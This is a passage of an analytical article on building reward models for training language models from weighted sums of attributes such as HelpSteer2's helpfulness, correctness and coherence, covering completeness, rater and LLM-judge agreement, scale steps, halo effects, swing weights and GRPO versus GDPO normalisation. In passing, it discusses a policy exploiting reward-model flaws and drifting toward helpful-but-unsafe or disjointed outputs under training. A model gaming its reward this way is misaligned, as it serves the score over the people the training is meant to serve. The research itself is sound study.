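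Reinforcement learning averages the learned reward r. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the field tacitly assumes that r leads to the same best policy as the true reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a weaker aim, order consistency, which only requires the reward model to put responses in the right order. That is enough for choosing the best of a dozen responses, but PPO also depends on the size of the differences between their rewards.

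## Do the attributes cover everything that matters in a response?

The theorems about weighted sums take the list of attributes as given, so they can't show whether it leaves anything out. Completeness, the requirement that every quality that matters has an attribute, therefore needs a separate test. If the list is incomplete, two responses can score the same on every attribute even though one is better, and no change of weights will give them different totals.

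### Testing for a missing attribute

The test for a missing attribute is to find two responses with the same score on every attribute and ask whether anyone still prefers one of them. If someone does, their reason usually points to the missing attribute. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes a similar question for a drug company. Two compounds cost the same to develop, have the same expected financial return, and differ only in that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that compound, it must value something besides money. Asking why may reveal its stated mission of extending human life, or its wish to attract good scientists.

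Suppose a user asks for a joke to open a wedding speech. Two jokes are equally short, simple and funny, but one relies on an ethnic stereotype. A HelpSteer2 annotator could give both a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so both would get the maximum goodness of 7.6, even though most hosts would prefer the joke without the stereotype.

Let a(x) be the row of attribute scores for response x. If the set of attributes is complete, the value of a response depends only on those scores, so v(x) = F(a(x)) for some function F. Two responses with the same scores must then have the same value. If the decision maker assigns different values to even one pair of responses with the same scores, the set is missing an attribute, and no function F, including a multiplicative function or a neural network, can make up for it.

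A preference between two equally scored responses can also come from a coarse scale. Suppose both responses get a 3 for correctness, but one omits a single detail and the other omits three. Someone who prefers the first for that reason is still judging correctness, so the set needs a finer correctness scale rather than another attribute.

The answer also depends on whom the analyst asks. The Department recommends involving the people a decision affects, studying their published statements, or having a team member play their part. A language model's responses can affect people other than the user, such as the subject of a false accusation.

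### Completeness depends on the responses

If all the available options do equally well on an attribute, dropping it won't change their ranking. But the Department advises caution, especially if other people will apply the same analysis to a series of decisions, because later options may differ on that attribute. This applies to reward models, which developers build from one collection of responses and then use to score responses from a newly trained model.

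The average coherence rating in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, and Wang and colleagues concluded that coherence is no longer difficult for strong models. Removing this attribute would have changed the ranking of few responses in the dataset. But a model trained with no reward for coherence could start producing disjointed text if such text scored well on the other attributes.

The same may be true of safety. About 86% of HelpSteer2's responses came from Nvidia models that had already been through alignment training, so blatantly unsafe responses were probably rare. An attribute that seems unnecessary in such a sample can become necessary once training changes the model's behaviour.

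New kinds of prompt also cause problems, even for attributes on the list. After PPO training with goodness as the reward, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, although correctness had the largest weight in the sum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model drifted because few HelpSteer2 prompts were multiple-choice questions.

### Safety in HelpSteer2

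HelpSteer2's annotators had to fail a response on safety if it contained hate speech, harassment, violent or sexually explicit content, profanity or stereotyping, or if it promoted illegal acts. The reward model doesn't predict this rating, but in 2024 it was good at preferring refusals in RewardBench's safety category, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Base model | Training data | Accuracy in the safety category |
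|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 92.8% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 | 91.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | 81.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer, the 2023 dataset | 56.8% |

Wang and colleagues hadn't expected this result, and suggested that the model may have learned to implicitly associate helpful responses with safe ones. The guidelines' eczema example fits this explanation, since the response that failed on safety also got low ratings for helpfulness and correctness.

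The safety score seems to depend more on the data than on which attributes the developers chose. The 2023 dataset has the same five attributes, but it led to a score 36 points lower with the same base model. Its prompts were all business tasks such as summarising a document, and only one annotator rated each response. HelpSteer2 has more conversational prompts and at least three annotators per response.

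The 70B model's RewardBench weights may also have helped, because they penalise verbosity, and refusals are often short. Goodness doesn't penalise verbosity, so the 92.8% doesn't apply to the reward that the team used for DPO and PPO.

A high benchmark score isn't evidence that the attributes are complete. Testing completeness requires pairs of responses with equal scores on every attribute, but a refusal and an answer to an unsafe request can differ in many ways, including length and tone. The association between safety and helpfulness can also disappear during training. Suppose nine out of ten unsafe responses in a sample are also unhelpful. A reward for helpfulness will steer the model away from those nine but not from the tenth, which is helpful and unsafe. As the model improves, more of its unsafe responses will be helpful.

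In some datasets the association is reversed. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features of responses that predict people's choices. They found that users of LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' responses, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A reward model trained on those votes could learn to score unsafe responses higher. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance.

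### A catch-all attribute

In HelpSteer2, safety could affect the total through helpfulness, which the guidelines describe as an "overall quality rating". Wang and colleagues had already collected the other four ratings "in addition to overall helpfulness" in 2023. Helpfulness is therefore a catch-all: a rater can lower it for any fault, including one that no other attribute covers. A set of attributes that includes a catch-all passes the completeness test almost by definition, since a rater who prefers one of two responses should also give it a higher overall rating.

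Helpfulness, as the catch-all, overlaps with the specific attributes, because a factual error lowers both helpfulness and correctness. It also makes it harder to tell why a response scored badly. If an annotator takes 2 points off helpfulness for a racist remark, goodness falls by 1.3, and the developer sees only that the response was rated less helpful. With a separate safety attribute, the developer could see the reason and decide how large the penalty should be.

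How much a catch-all attribute covers depends on how annotators understand it. If a user asks for a phishing email, a convincing one is fully in the spirit of the prompt and so earns a 4, although few people would rate its overall quality highly. Annotators who follow the description of each level will therefore rate how well the response gives the user what they wanted, and may ignore harm to others.

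*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked annotators to compare responses and explain their choices, then used a language model to check the explanations for 24 factors outside the HelpSteer attributes, such as politeness, empathy and persuasiveness. Factors closely related to the attributes appeared in 90.1% of explanations, other style factors in 5.9%, and agreement with the user's views or biases in 1.4%. This suggests that the attributes cover most of what annotators consciously consider. But the guidelines had told annotators to focus on substance, and people may not mention, or even notice, that they preferred a response because it agreed with them.

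*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the series, also includes preferences between whole responses, from three to five annotators for each pair. Like a catch-all attribute, a direct comparison lets annotators take everything into account. But it doesn't show which qualities determined their preference, and separate attributes were originally used to show this.

### Longer lists and rubrics

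Adding attributes can also improve coverage. Wang, Xiong and colleagues presented the reward model ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It has 19 attributes from eight datasets, with weights that change from prompt to prompt. The attributes include the five from HelpSteer, five for code, separate ratings of truthfulness and honesty, and one for safety. At least four are overall quality scores, so ArmoRM also relies on catch-alls. The team kept similar attributes separate when different judges had rated them under different instructions.

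The list reflects which datasets were available. Raiffa's top-down procedure would make a missing branch of the hierarchy easier to notice. ArmoRM fills two gaps in HelpSteer2, safety and code. Yet its accuracy in RewardBench's safety category was 92.2%, slightly below that of the 70B HelpSteer2 model, which has no safety attribute. The benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a set of attributes includes safety. The safety attribute may still be useful, since ArmoRM uses a much smaller base model.

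With rubric rewards, each prompt's rubric must be complete on its own. Under the invented rubric for a baby's fever, a response can meet all three positive criteria, avoid aspirin, and still recommend ten times the safe dose of paracetamol. It scores 1, the same as a response with the right dose, so the rubric is incomplete.

The author of a rubric can list only the mistakes they foresee, and a model in training may produce others. A rubric with four two-level criteria allows 2⁴ = 16 combinations of scores, compared with 5⁵ = 3,125 for HelpSteer2's five attributes. The rubric is complete only if all possible responses with the same combination of scores are equally good. A developer with a separate rubric for each of 10,000 prompts would have to check this for every rubric. Adding an overall quality criterion to each rubric would help, but it would bring back the drawbacks of a catch-all.

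### Predicting preferences from attributes

Researchers can estimate how much a set of attributes misses by using it to predict people's overall preferences. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward model this way in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They wanted attributes diverse enough to cover the broad concept of preference without much overlap, and chose 13, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, level of detail, bias and repetition. They also added the length of the response. A language model scored each response on the 13 attributes, and logistic regression found the weights that best predicted which of two responses people preferred. This is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the 13 scores and the length.

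They trained on 20,000 examples each from HH-RLHF and SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. For comparison, they trained a conventional reward model that takes the response as input and outputs one number. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses to a prompt, and had Claude 2 pick between that response and a random one from the same 16.

| Reward model | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on SHP |
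|---|---|---|
| Attributes scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Attributes scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Conventional, built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows use the same base model. On HH-RLHF, the attributes did clearly better than the conventional model, so they seem to have captured most of what it could learn from the data. On SHP, the difference is smaller than the standard errors of about 4 points. Neither result measures how much of people's preferences the attributes leave unexplained, because the conventional model is a weak baseline with little training data and Claude 2 was used in place of human judges. Helpfulness was also one of the attributes, and it had the largest weight when GPT-3.5 scored them, so part of the success may come from a single catch-all attribute.

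A short list of attributes may even have an advantage. In another experiment, Go and colleagues used an existing reward model as the reference for true preference, trained new models to imitate it, and used them to select from up to 256 responses. The attribute-based models stayed closer to the reference than the conventional one did, which suggests that they had fewer flaws to exploit. But this experiment can't show that the attributes miss a quality people value if the reference model ignores it too.

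*Dataset Featurization* (2025) replaced the hand-picked attributes with ones that a program found in the text without using people's preferences. The results were comparable with the same number of attributes and better with more. The hand-picked list therefore probably left out something useful, although extra attributes can also help by measuring a quality already on the list more finely.

The gains from adding attributes may shrink quickly. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* used sparse autoencoders, which break a text's numerical representation into many features, with only a few active at once. In six preference datasets, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal. One was the use of several paragraphs with headings, which isn't among HelpSteer2's attributes.

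The attributes that matter also vary with the task and the raters. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) found that correctness, plausibility and thoroughness were among the best predictors of preference among the explanations that language models give for their answers. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users like jokes and informality, while annotators of the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets dislike them. An attribute set without informality might be incomplete for both groups but nearly complete for raters who are indifferent to it.

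### Missing attributes, noise and the wrong formula

A failure to predict overall ratings doesn't prove that an attribute is missing. The raters may be inconsistent, or the formula may combine the attributes wrongly. Suppose each response has fixed attribute scores. Let y be one rater's overall rating of a response, m the average rating it would get from a very large number of raters, and g the average of m over all responses with the same attribute scores. If a formula predicts a rating f from those scores, its average squared error on new ratings is

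average of (y − f)² = average of (y − m)² + average of (m − g)² + average of (g − f)²

The first term on the right is the variation between raters, the second comes from missing attributes, and the third comes from using the wrong formula. Replacing a weighted sum with a better formula reduces only the third term.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, measured the third part for hotel reviews. Tripadvisor guests rate a hotel overall from 1 to 5 stars, and rate its value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality on the same scale. For 332,349 reviews from 2019, a weighted sum of the six attributes predicted the overall rating with an average squared error of 0.245, a typical miss of about half a star. The lowest error possible for any formula in which a higher attribute rating never lowers the prediction was 0.204. Using a weighted sum therefore accounted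 for 0.041, or about 17%, of the error. For business, couples and family trips, the share was 14% to 15%.

These shares may be too low because Kitch and Shah measured the error of their best possible formula on the same reviews they used to fit it, so the formula also matched some of the noise. The remaining 83% or so reflects both missing attributes, such as breakfast, and differences between guests, and the data can't separate the two. The proportions may also be quite different for language model responses.

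*PrefPalette* (2025) suggests another approach, because it predicts preferences from a representation of the response's content as well as from attributes. If such a model predicts better than one with attributes alone, the attributes may miss something in the content. Part of the improvement may instead come from a better formula for combining the attributes, because content also helps the model judge which attributes matter in a given context.

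The completeness test avoids this problem. When two responses have equal scores on every attribute, every formula rates them equal, so a wrong formula can't explain a preference between them. Repeated judgements can then show whether the preference is noise or comes from a missing attribute. If 16 of 20 raters choose the same response, noise is an unlikely explanation, because 20 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. An even split could be noise, or half the raters may like jokes and the other half dislike them. In the second case, each rater would probably make the same choice again if asked later.

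Cleaning the data can remove this evidence. Wang and colleagues discarded about 10% of HelpSteer2's samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. In total, they and their contractor excluded about half of all annotations. Many of the excluded annotations were probably careless, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some disagreement reflects individual preferences. Where annotators disagreed because some of them cared about a quality outside the five attributes, the filter removed the examples that would have shown the attributes were incomplete.

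## Can each attribute be scored on its own, and on what scale?

A complete set of attributes is still of little use if raters can't agree on what level a response reaches on each one (measurability) or can't score one attribute without judging the others (decomposability). Adding the ratings also assumes that the steps on each scale are equal and that the weights suit the ranges of the scales.

### How closely HelpSteer2's annotators agreed

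Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic squares the difference between two annotators' ratings of the same response, so a difference of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a difference of 1. It then compares the average with what would result from shuffling the ratings among the responses:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between annotators) ÷ (average squared difference after shuffling)

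Perfect agreement gives 1, and ratings that have nothing to do with the response give about 0. They reported kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

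Some of the first increase came from clearer guidelines. For example, annotators had been unsure whether coherence should take account of earlier turns in a conversation. But the team also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and when a response had five sets of ratings, it kept only the three closest to each other.

Keeping only the three closest ratings raises kappa even if the ratings are worthless. Suppose five annotators ignore the response and each toss a coin to choose between 0 and 4. At least three will always agree, so keeping the three closest ratings gives a kappa of 1. HelpSteer2's selection was much milder, because it averaged 3.41 annotators per response, which means only about a fifth of responses had five.

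The final filter discarded samples with widely differing helpfulness ratings, without changing any ratings. This raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but only by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which the filter didn't use. Two new annotators would therefore probably agree less closely on a new response than the last row suggests.

The low kappa for coherence has another cause. Nearly all the responses were coherent, so even shuffled ratings would be close together. Kappa and the published spreads imply that two annotators typically differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points on coherence and by 0.8 to 0.9 on helpfulness. (The lower figures apply if the spreads describe single ratings, and the higher ones if they describe averages of three.) Annotators disagreed by about the same amount on both attributes, but the responses varied less in coherence. This is still a problem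 for a reward model, because a second annotator would reproduce less than half of the variation in one annotator's coherence ratings.

### Agreement among model judges

In newer reward designs, a language model often does the rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several judges on samples from seven datasets with human ratings, including HelpSteer2, and measured how often each judge's rating exactly matched the rounded average of the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched it 54.6% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 46.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 39.2%, while a constant guess matched it 60.0% of the time.

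The constant guess does well because the human ratings bunch together, but its kappa would be 0. The judges have higher kappas, so their ratings contain some information. However, kappa averaged only 0.31 between judges and human labels, compared with 0.66 between pairs of judges. These averages also include Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. High agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that they measure what the human annotators measured. Taking the median of several judges' ratings didn't significantly improve on the most accurate judge.

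One system, Perplexity's Decider, did beat the constant guess. This classifier, which is similar to Jev, reached 63.1%, but its training data included HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. The comparison may also be unfair to the other judges, because Rao and Callison-Burch wrote short descriptions of the attributes for them instead of giving them the annotators' full guidelines.

Judges also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 essays written for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe model's, although all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Asking the same model several times made its scores more stable but not more accurate.

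A severe judge takes roughly the same amount off every response, which doesn't affect their ranking as long as the judge stays the same. But replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 as the judge lowered the average score by 133 points. A developer who made that change during training would see the reward fall even if the responses were just as good.

### Are the steps on a scale equal?

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only which level is higher. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also stand for equal differences in what the scale measures. Celsius is an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

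Wang and colleagues call HelpSteer2's attributes ordinal, and give this as their reason for penalising large disagreements more heavily. But they do this by squaring the differences, which treats the steps between levels as equal. The reward model's training, which minimises squared prediction error, and the goodness formula also treat the steps as equal. The annotators matched each response to a description of a level, which gives the order of the levels but not the distance between them.

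Unequal steps between ratings can reverse a ranking. Suppose two responses have the same helpfulness rating, but response A gets 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, while response B gets 3 and 4. From these two attributes, the goodness formula gives A 0.8 × 4 + 0.45 × 2 = 4.1 and B 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2, so B ranks higher. Now suppose that the last step of correctness, from nearly right to fully right, is twice as large as the others. On a scale with equal steps, A's correctness would then be 5 and its score 4.0 + 0.9 = 4.9. A would rank above B, although no annotator has changed their judgement of which response is more correct.

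The Department for Communities and Local Government tells analysts to check that a scale has equal steps by comparing differences. In its example, a family choosing a toaster scores a price of £30 at 0, £25 at 42 and £20 at 84. These scores are right only if saving £5 is worth as much to the family at £30 as at £25. If several people do the scoring, the department recommends giving them examples with suggested scores. It also describes MACBETH, a procedure in which people describe the difference between each pair of options in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", and a program finds numbers that fit all their answers.

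The steps on a model judge's rating scale may be unequal too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings for each response and found that they bunched near the top of the scale. Responses that people preferred often got more than 8 out of 10, and those they rejected got only slightly less. Moving from 8 to 9 may therefore take a larger improvement than moving from 3 to 4. At least one rating in five also differed from the judge's most frequent rating of the same response. This inconsistency matters more when most ratings are within a point or two of each other.

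Even the labels on a scale affect an LLM judge's ratings. According to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), replacing ordinary numbers with Roman numerals usually brought GPT-4o's ratings closer to the reference scores, but generally made the ratings of DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models less accurate. Each judge also favoured certain scores.

Sunkavalli tested whether judges compress the scale, scoring weak essays too generously and strong ones too harshly. All 11 judges did so on two of four sets of English essays. The pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. Compression does more harm than severity because it shrinks the differences between responses, which gives the attribute less influence in a sum, and subtracting a constant can't correct this.

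For a rubric criterion with a yes-or-no answer, the question of equal steps arises only if the judge reports a degree of confidence instead.

### Can raters judge one attribute at a time?

The Department for Communities and Local Government tests preferential independence by asking whether a person can score the options on one attribute without knowing their scores on the others. But a "no" can also mean that the rater can't tell which level a response reaches, in which case the attributes aren't decomposable.

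Most of HelpSteer2's attributes can usually be scored on their own. For example, an annotator can check a response's facts without considering its vocabulary. But a response at the bottom of the coherence scale is incomprehensible, so annotators can't check its facts. Helpfulness, the catch-all attribute, can never be scored on its own, because annotators can't judge a response's overall usefulness without considering whether it is correct.

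Raters may also mix up attributes that they could in principle separate. The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented in 1920, occurs when an overall impression influences ratings of particular qualities. For example, a rater who likes the style of a response may overrate its accuracy. A correlation between ratings isn't enough to show a halo effect, because people who write clearly may also get more facts right.

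To separate the two, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency being rated, such as grammar or argument. If a judge who rates an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to rate it higher than predicted on argument, the differences between actual and predicted ratings are correlated. He used this correlation to measure halo. It averaged 0.26 on the Brazilian essays and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

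His comparison with trained human raters was inconclusive. At first the judges seemed to show more halo than humans, but the human ratings came from a different exam. When he had the judges score the same essays as the humans, on the same qualities, the result was the opposite:

| Essay set | Model judges, median | Model judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
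| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli had obtained values of only 0.00 to 0.26 from the same human ratings when he fitted the model to them alone. He regards the question as unresolved because the measure depends so heavily on how the analyst fits the model.

Scoring each quality in a separate request had a clearer effect. The median halo among six cheap judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of them. This experiment wasn't part of his pre-registered plan, but it compared the same judges on the same essays. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, judging one criterion at a time cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging a whole rubric at once.

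If a judge instead writes all its ratings in one answer, it produces each later rating from text that includes the earlier ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing a judge a score from a previous evaluation makes its own score less independent. The study did not test ratings of other attributes, so it is only indirect evidence that a judge's rating of one attribute affects its rating of the next.

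A more direct test is to alter one quality of a text and see which ratings change. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of alteration, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that the language models of the time confused one quality with another. If adding a factual error also lowers the coherence rating, a shared cause such as the writer's ability can't explain the drop, because only the facts have changed.

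HelpSteer2's ratings may contain halo, since each annotator rated all five attributes of a response together. High kappa doesn't rule this out, because two annotators who share a good impression of a response may both give it a 4 for correctness without checking its facts. The reward model has a similar weakness, because it calculates all five predictions from one internal summary of the response, using a separate set of weights for each. It can also learn to reproduce whatever annotators' overall impressions added to the ratings.

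### Why weights need ranges

If a developer says that safety matters twice as much as helpfulness, the statement has no definite meaning until they say which change in safety they are comparing with which change in helpfulness. Most people would say that safety matters less than twice as much if its scale runs from slightly impolite to polite, but far more if it runs from instructions for poisoning someone to a harmless answer.

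A swing weight supplies this information. The analyst gives a weight of 100 to the attribute whose swing from worst to best is worth most to the decision maker, and 50 to an attribute whose swing is worth half as much. The weight depends on how much the options differ on the attribute as well as on how much the person cares about it. In an example from the Department for Communities and Local Government, someone choosing between five cars may not care about price if the cars differ by only £200, but may care a great deal if they differ by £2,000. The toaster family considers even toasting essential but gives it only 15 points out of 100, because all the toasters on its shortlist toast fairly evenly. Similarly, safety can get a lower weight than maintenance costs when all the options are about equally safe.

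Weights also depend on the units. If a developer changes the helpfulness scale from 0–4 to 0–100 but keeps the old weight, the same improvement in helpfulness adds 25 times as much to the total.

The three attributes in HelpSteer2's goodness formula all run from 0 to 4, but the responses don't use the three scales equally. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough idea of how much each attribute separates one response from another:

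| Attribute | Weight | Share of total weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 34% | 1.27 | 0.83 | 39% |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 42% | 1.27 | 1.02 | 48% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 24% | 0.65 | 0.29 | 14% |

Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but its share falls to about 14% when each weight is multiplied by the spread of that attribute's ratings. With the spreads from the 2023 dataset, whose responses came from a weaker model, its share would be 19%. These spreads are of human ratings. The reward model's predictions, which the team used in training, probably vary less, especially for attributes that are hard to predict.

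The lower share may be correct, because coherence should seldom decide between responses if nearly all of them are coherent. The weight represents the value of a one-point improvement, while the share in the last column also depends on which responses are in the dataset. The formula therefore doesn't imply that coherence accounts for a quarter of the differences in reward.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

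In a rubric where every criterion has the same two levels and the same weight, it might seem that every criterion must have the same influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, showed that this is false if the judge gives continuous scores. Their judge's score for a criterion is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". They define the reward gain of a criterion as

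gain = average score of responses that satisfy it − average score of responses that don't

A criterion with weight w therefore has an effective weight of w × gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 between criteria. A judge tends to score some criteria more decisively than others, and those criteria count for more.

For example, suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10. One response satisfies only the first, and another satisfies only the other two. If all the scores are at their averages, and the average for an unsatisfied criterion is 0, the response that satisfies fewer criteria scores higher, with 30 ÷ 3 = 10 against 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7.

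Fan and colleagues divide the difference in reward between two responses into three parts. The first is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, and it always favours the response that satisfies more criteria. The second comes from the unequal gains, and the third from noise in the judge's scores. In the example, the first part is 5.6 in favour of the better response, but the second is 8.9 against it. On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct answer for every criterion, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the second part favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when it didn't.

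Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, and the rankings got worse, even though they used the correct answers, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups of responses ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric, and from 14.9% to 12.4% on a second dataset. This happened because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and the noise in each is typically 2 points, the noise after division is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. The second criterion, which the judge's scores track less well, then adds ten times as much noise as the first.

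Limiting extreme scores worked better than equalising the gains. For each group of responses, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2% and 16.1%. Training Mistral-7B with the limited scores as rewards raised its score on the WritingBench test from 43.3 to 52.2, while training with the original scores raised it to 45.8.

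The importance weights supplied with PointRubric didn't reliably improve the ranking. Compared with equal weights, they lowered the share of correctly ordered groups in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. But these tests define the correct order by the number of criteria each response satisfies, which counts every criterion equally, so they can't show whether importance weights would bring the ranking closer to what people value.

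### Normalising each reward before adding

Another way to deal with unequal spreads is to measure them during training. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and compares their total rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each total, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that normalizing the total this way discards information when it combines several rewards. For example, with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the better response 0.71 and the other −0.71, whether the better one scores higher on both rewards or scores higher on one and ties on the other.

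Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding:

A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁) ÷ SD₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − meanₙ) ÷ SDₙ

Here rᵢ is the response's score on reward i, and meanᵢ and SDᵢ are that reward's average and standard deviation within the group. A final step rescales the results for the whole batch of prompts. Before that step, a response that wins on both rewards now gets 1.41, and one that wins on a single reward gets 0.71.

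GDPO usually gave better results than GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of its responses had the right format, compared with 76.3%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, another small model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. Other developers have adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards to train a model that searches for information.

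But better training results don't show that the weights in GDPO are the intended ones. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives it an effective weight of wᵢ ÷ SDᵢ, which changes from one group of responses to the next. Suppose seven of a group's eight responses have a coherence rating of 4 and the other has a 3. The average is 3.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the weakest response gets (3 − 3.875) ÷ 0.354 = −2.47 for coherence. If its rating were 0, the average would be 3.5 and the standard deviation would be 1.414. It would still get −2.47, so an incomprehensible response would be penalized no more than a slightly unclear one.

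This is the opposite of swing weighting, in which the car buyer gives price a small weight if prices differ little. GDPO enlarges small differences until they are as large as any other. It also enlarges noise, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, because when responses hardly differ in coherence, much of the difference in their ratings may be rater error.

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over a whole dataset would keep the weights constant, but they could still be wrong. With HelpSteer2's standard deviations, one point of coherence would be worth 0.45 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.69, and one point of correctness 0.80 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 0.63. This would reverse the priority in the original formula, where a point of correctness is worth 1.8 times as much as a point of coherence. To preserve the meaning of the weights, a developer can instead divide each reward by a fixed range, such as 4 for a 0-to-4 rating,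 and multiply it by the swing weight for that range.

Even then, the weights don't determine what the model learns first. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct mathematical answers and another for staying within a length limit, which was much easier to learn. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the AIME responses were too long, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly increased it. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

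## Do two attributes count the same quality twice?

Even if each weight suits its scale, a weighted sum counts a quality too heavily when two attributes cover it. For example, transport planners sometimes list both the number of accidents a scheme would prevent and the money those accidents would have cost. The Department for Communities and Local Government accepts this repetition in a table that helps people understand the decision, but tells analysts to remove it before they choose between schemes so that the same accidents don't count twice.

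### Correlation is not redundancy

Attributes can be related in three ways that are easy to confuse:

| Relation | Meaning | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Responses that score high on one attribute tend to score high on the other | Calculate it from the ratings |
| Redundancy | Both attributes credit the same value | Ask whether a difference on one still matters when the other is equal |
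| Interaction | The worth of one attribute depends on the level of the other | Ask whether preferences change when the other attribute's level changes |

Ratings alone can't show that two attributes are redundant, because correlation depends on which responses are in the dataset, while redundancy and interaction depend on what someone wants.

The Department illustrates this with a drug company that scores new compounds on commercial value and medical need. The scores are correlated, because a drug for a serious and widespread disease usually sells well. If the company cares only about money, medical need matters only because it leads to sales, and scoring both counts the sales twice. If the company also wants to extend lives, medical need has a value of its own. The correlation may be the same in both cases, so the Department concludes that judging double counting requires knowing the organisation's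 values.

The Department compares two compounds that differ only in medical need. This comparison can reveal a missing attribute, and the Department also uses it to test for double counting. If a company is indifferent between the two compounds, it should drop medical need or give it a weight of zero.

A careful swing-weight question would give the same result because it holds the other attributes fixed. People double count when they forget to hold them fixed. For example, they may include the extra sales that usually come with a rise in medical need when they are asked what that rise is worth.

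Attributes can also be redundant without being positively correlated. Suppose a reader wants to check a claim, and a rubric gives one point for a link to the source and another for a full reference. Most responses include only one of these, so the two scores may be negatively correlated. But a reader who has the link gains little from the reference, and a response with both gets credit twice for being easy to check. The reference's value depends on whether there is a link, so the preferences also interact. This is why the Department expects a check for preferential independence to reveal double counting. It says the sign is that someone scoring options on one attribute wants to look at their scores on the other.

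### Is correctness separate from helpfulness?

Wang and colleagues published the correlation of each HelpSteer attribute with helpfulness:

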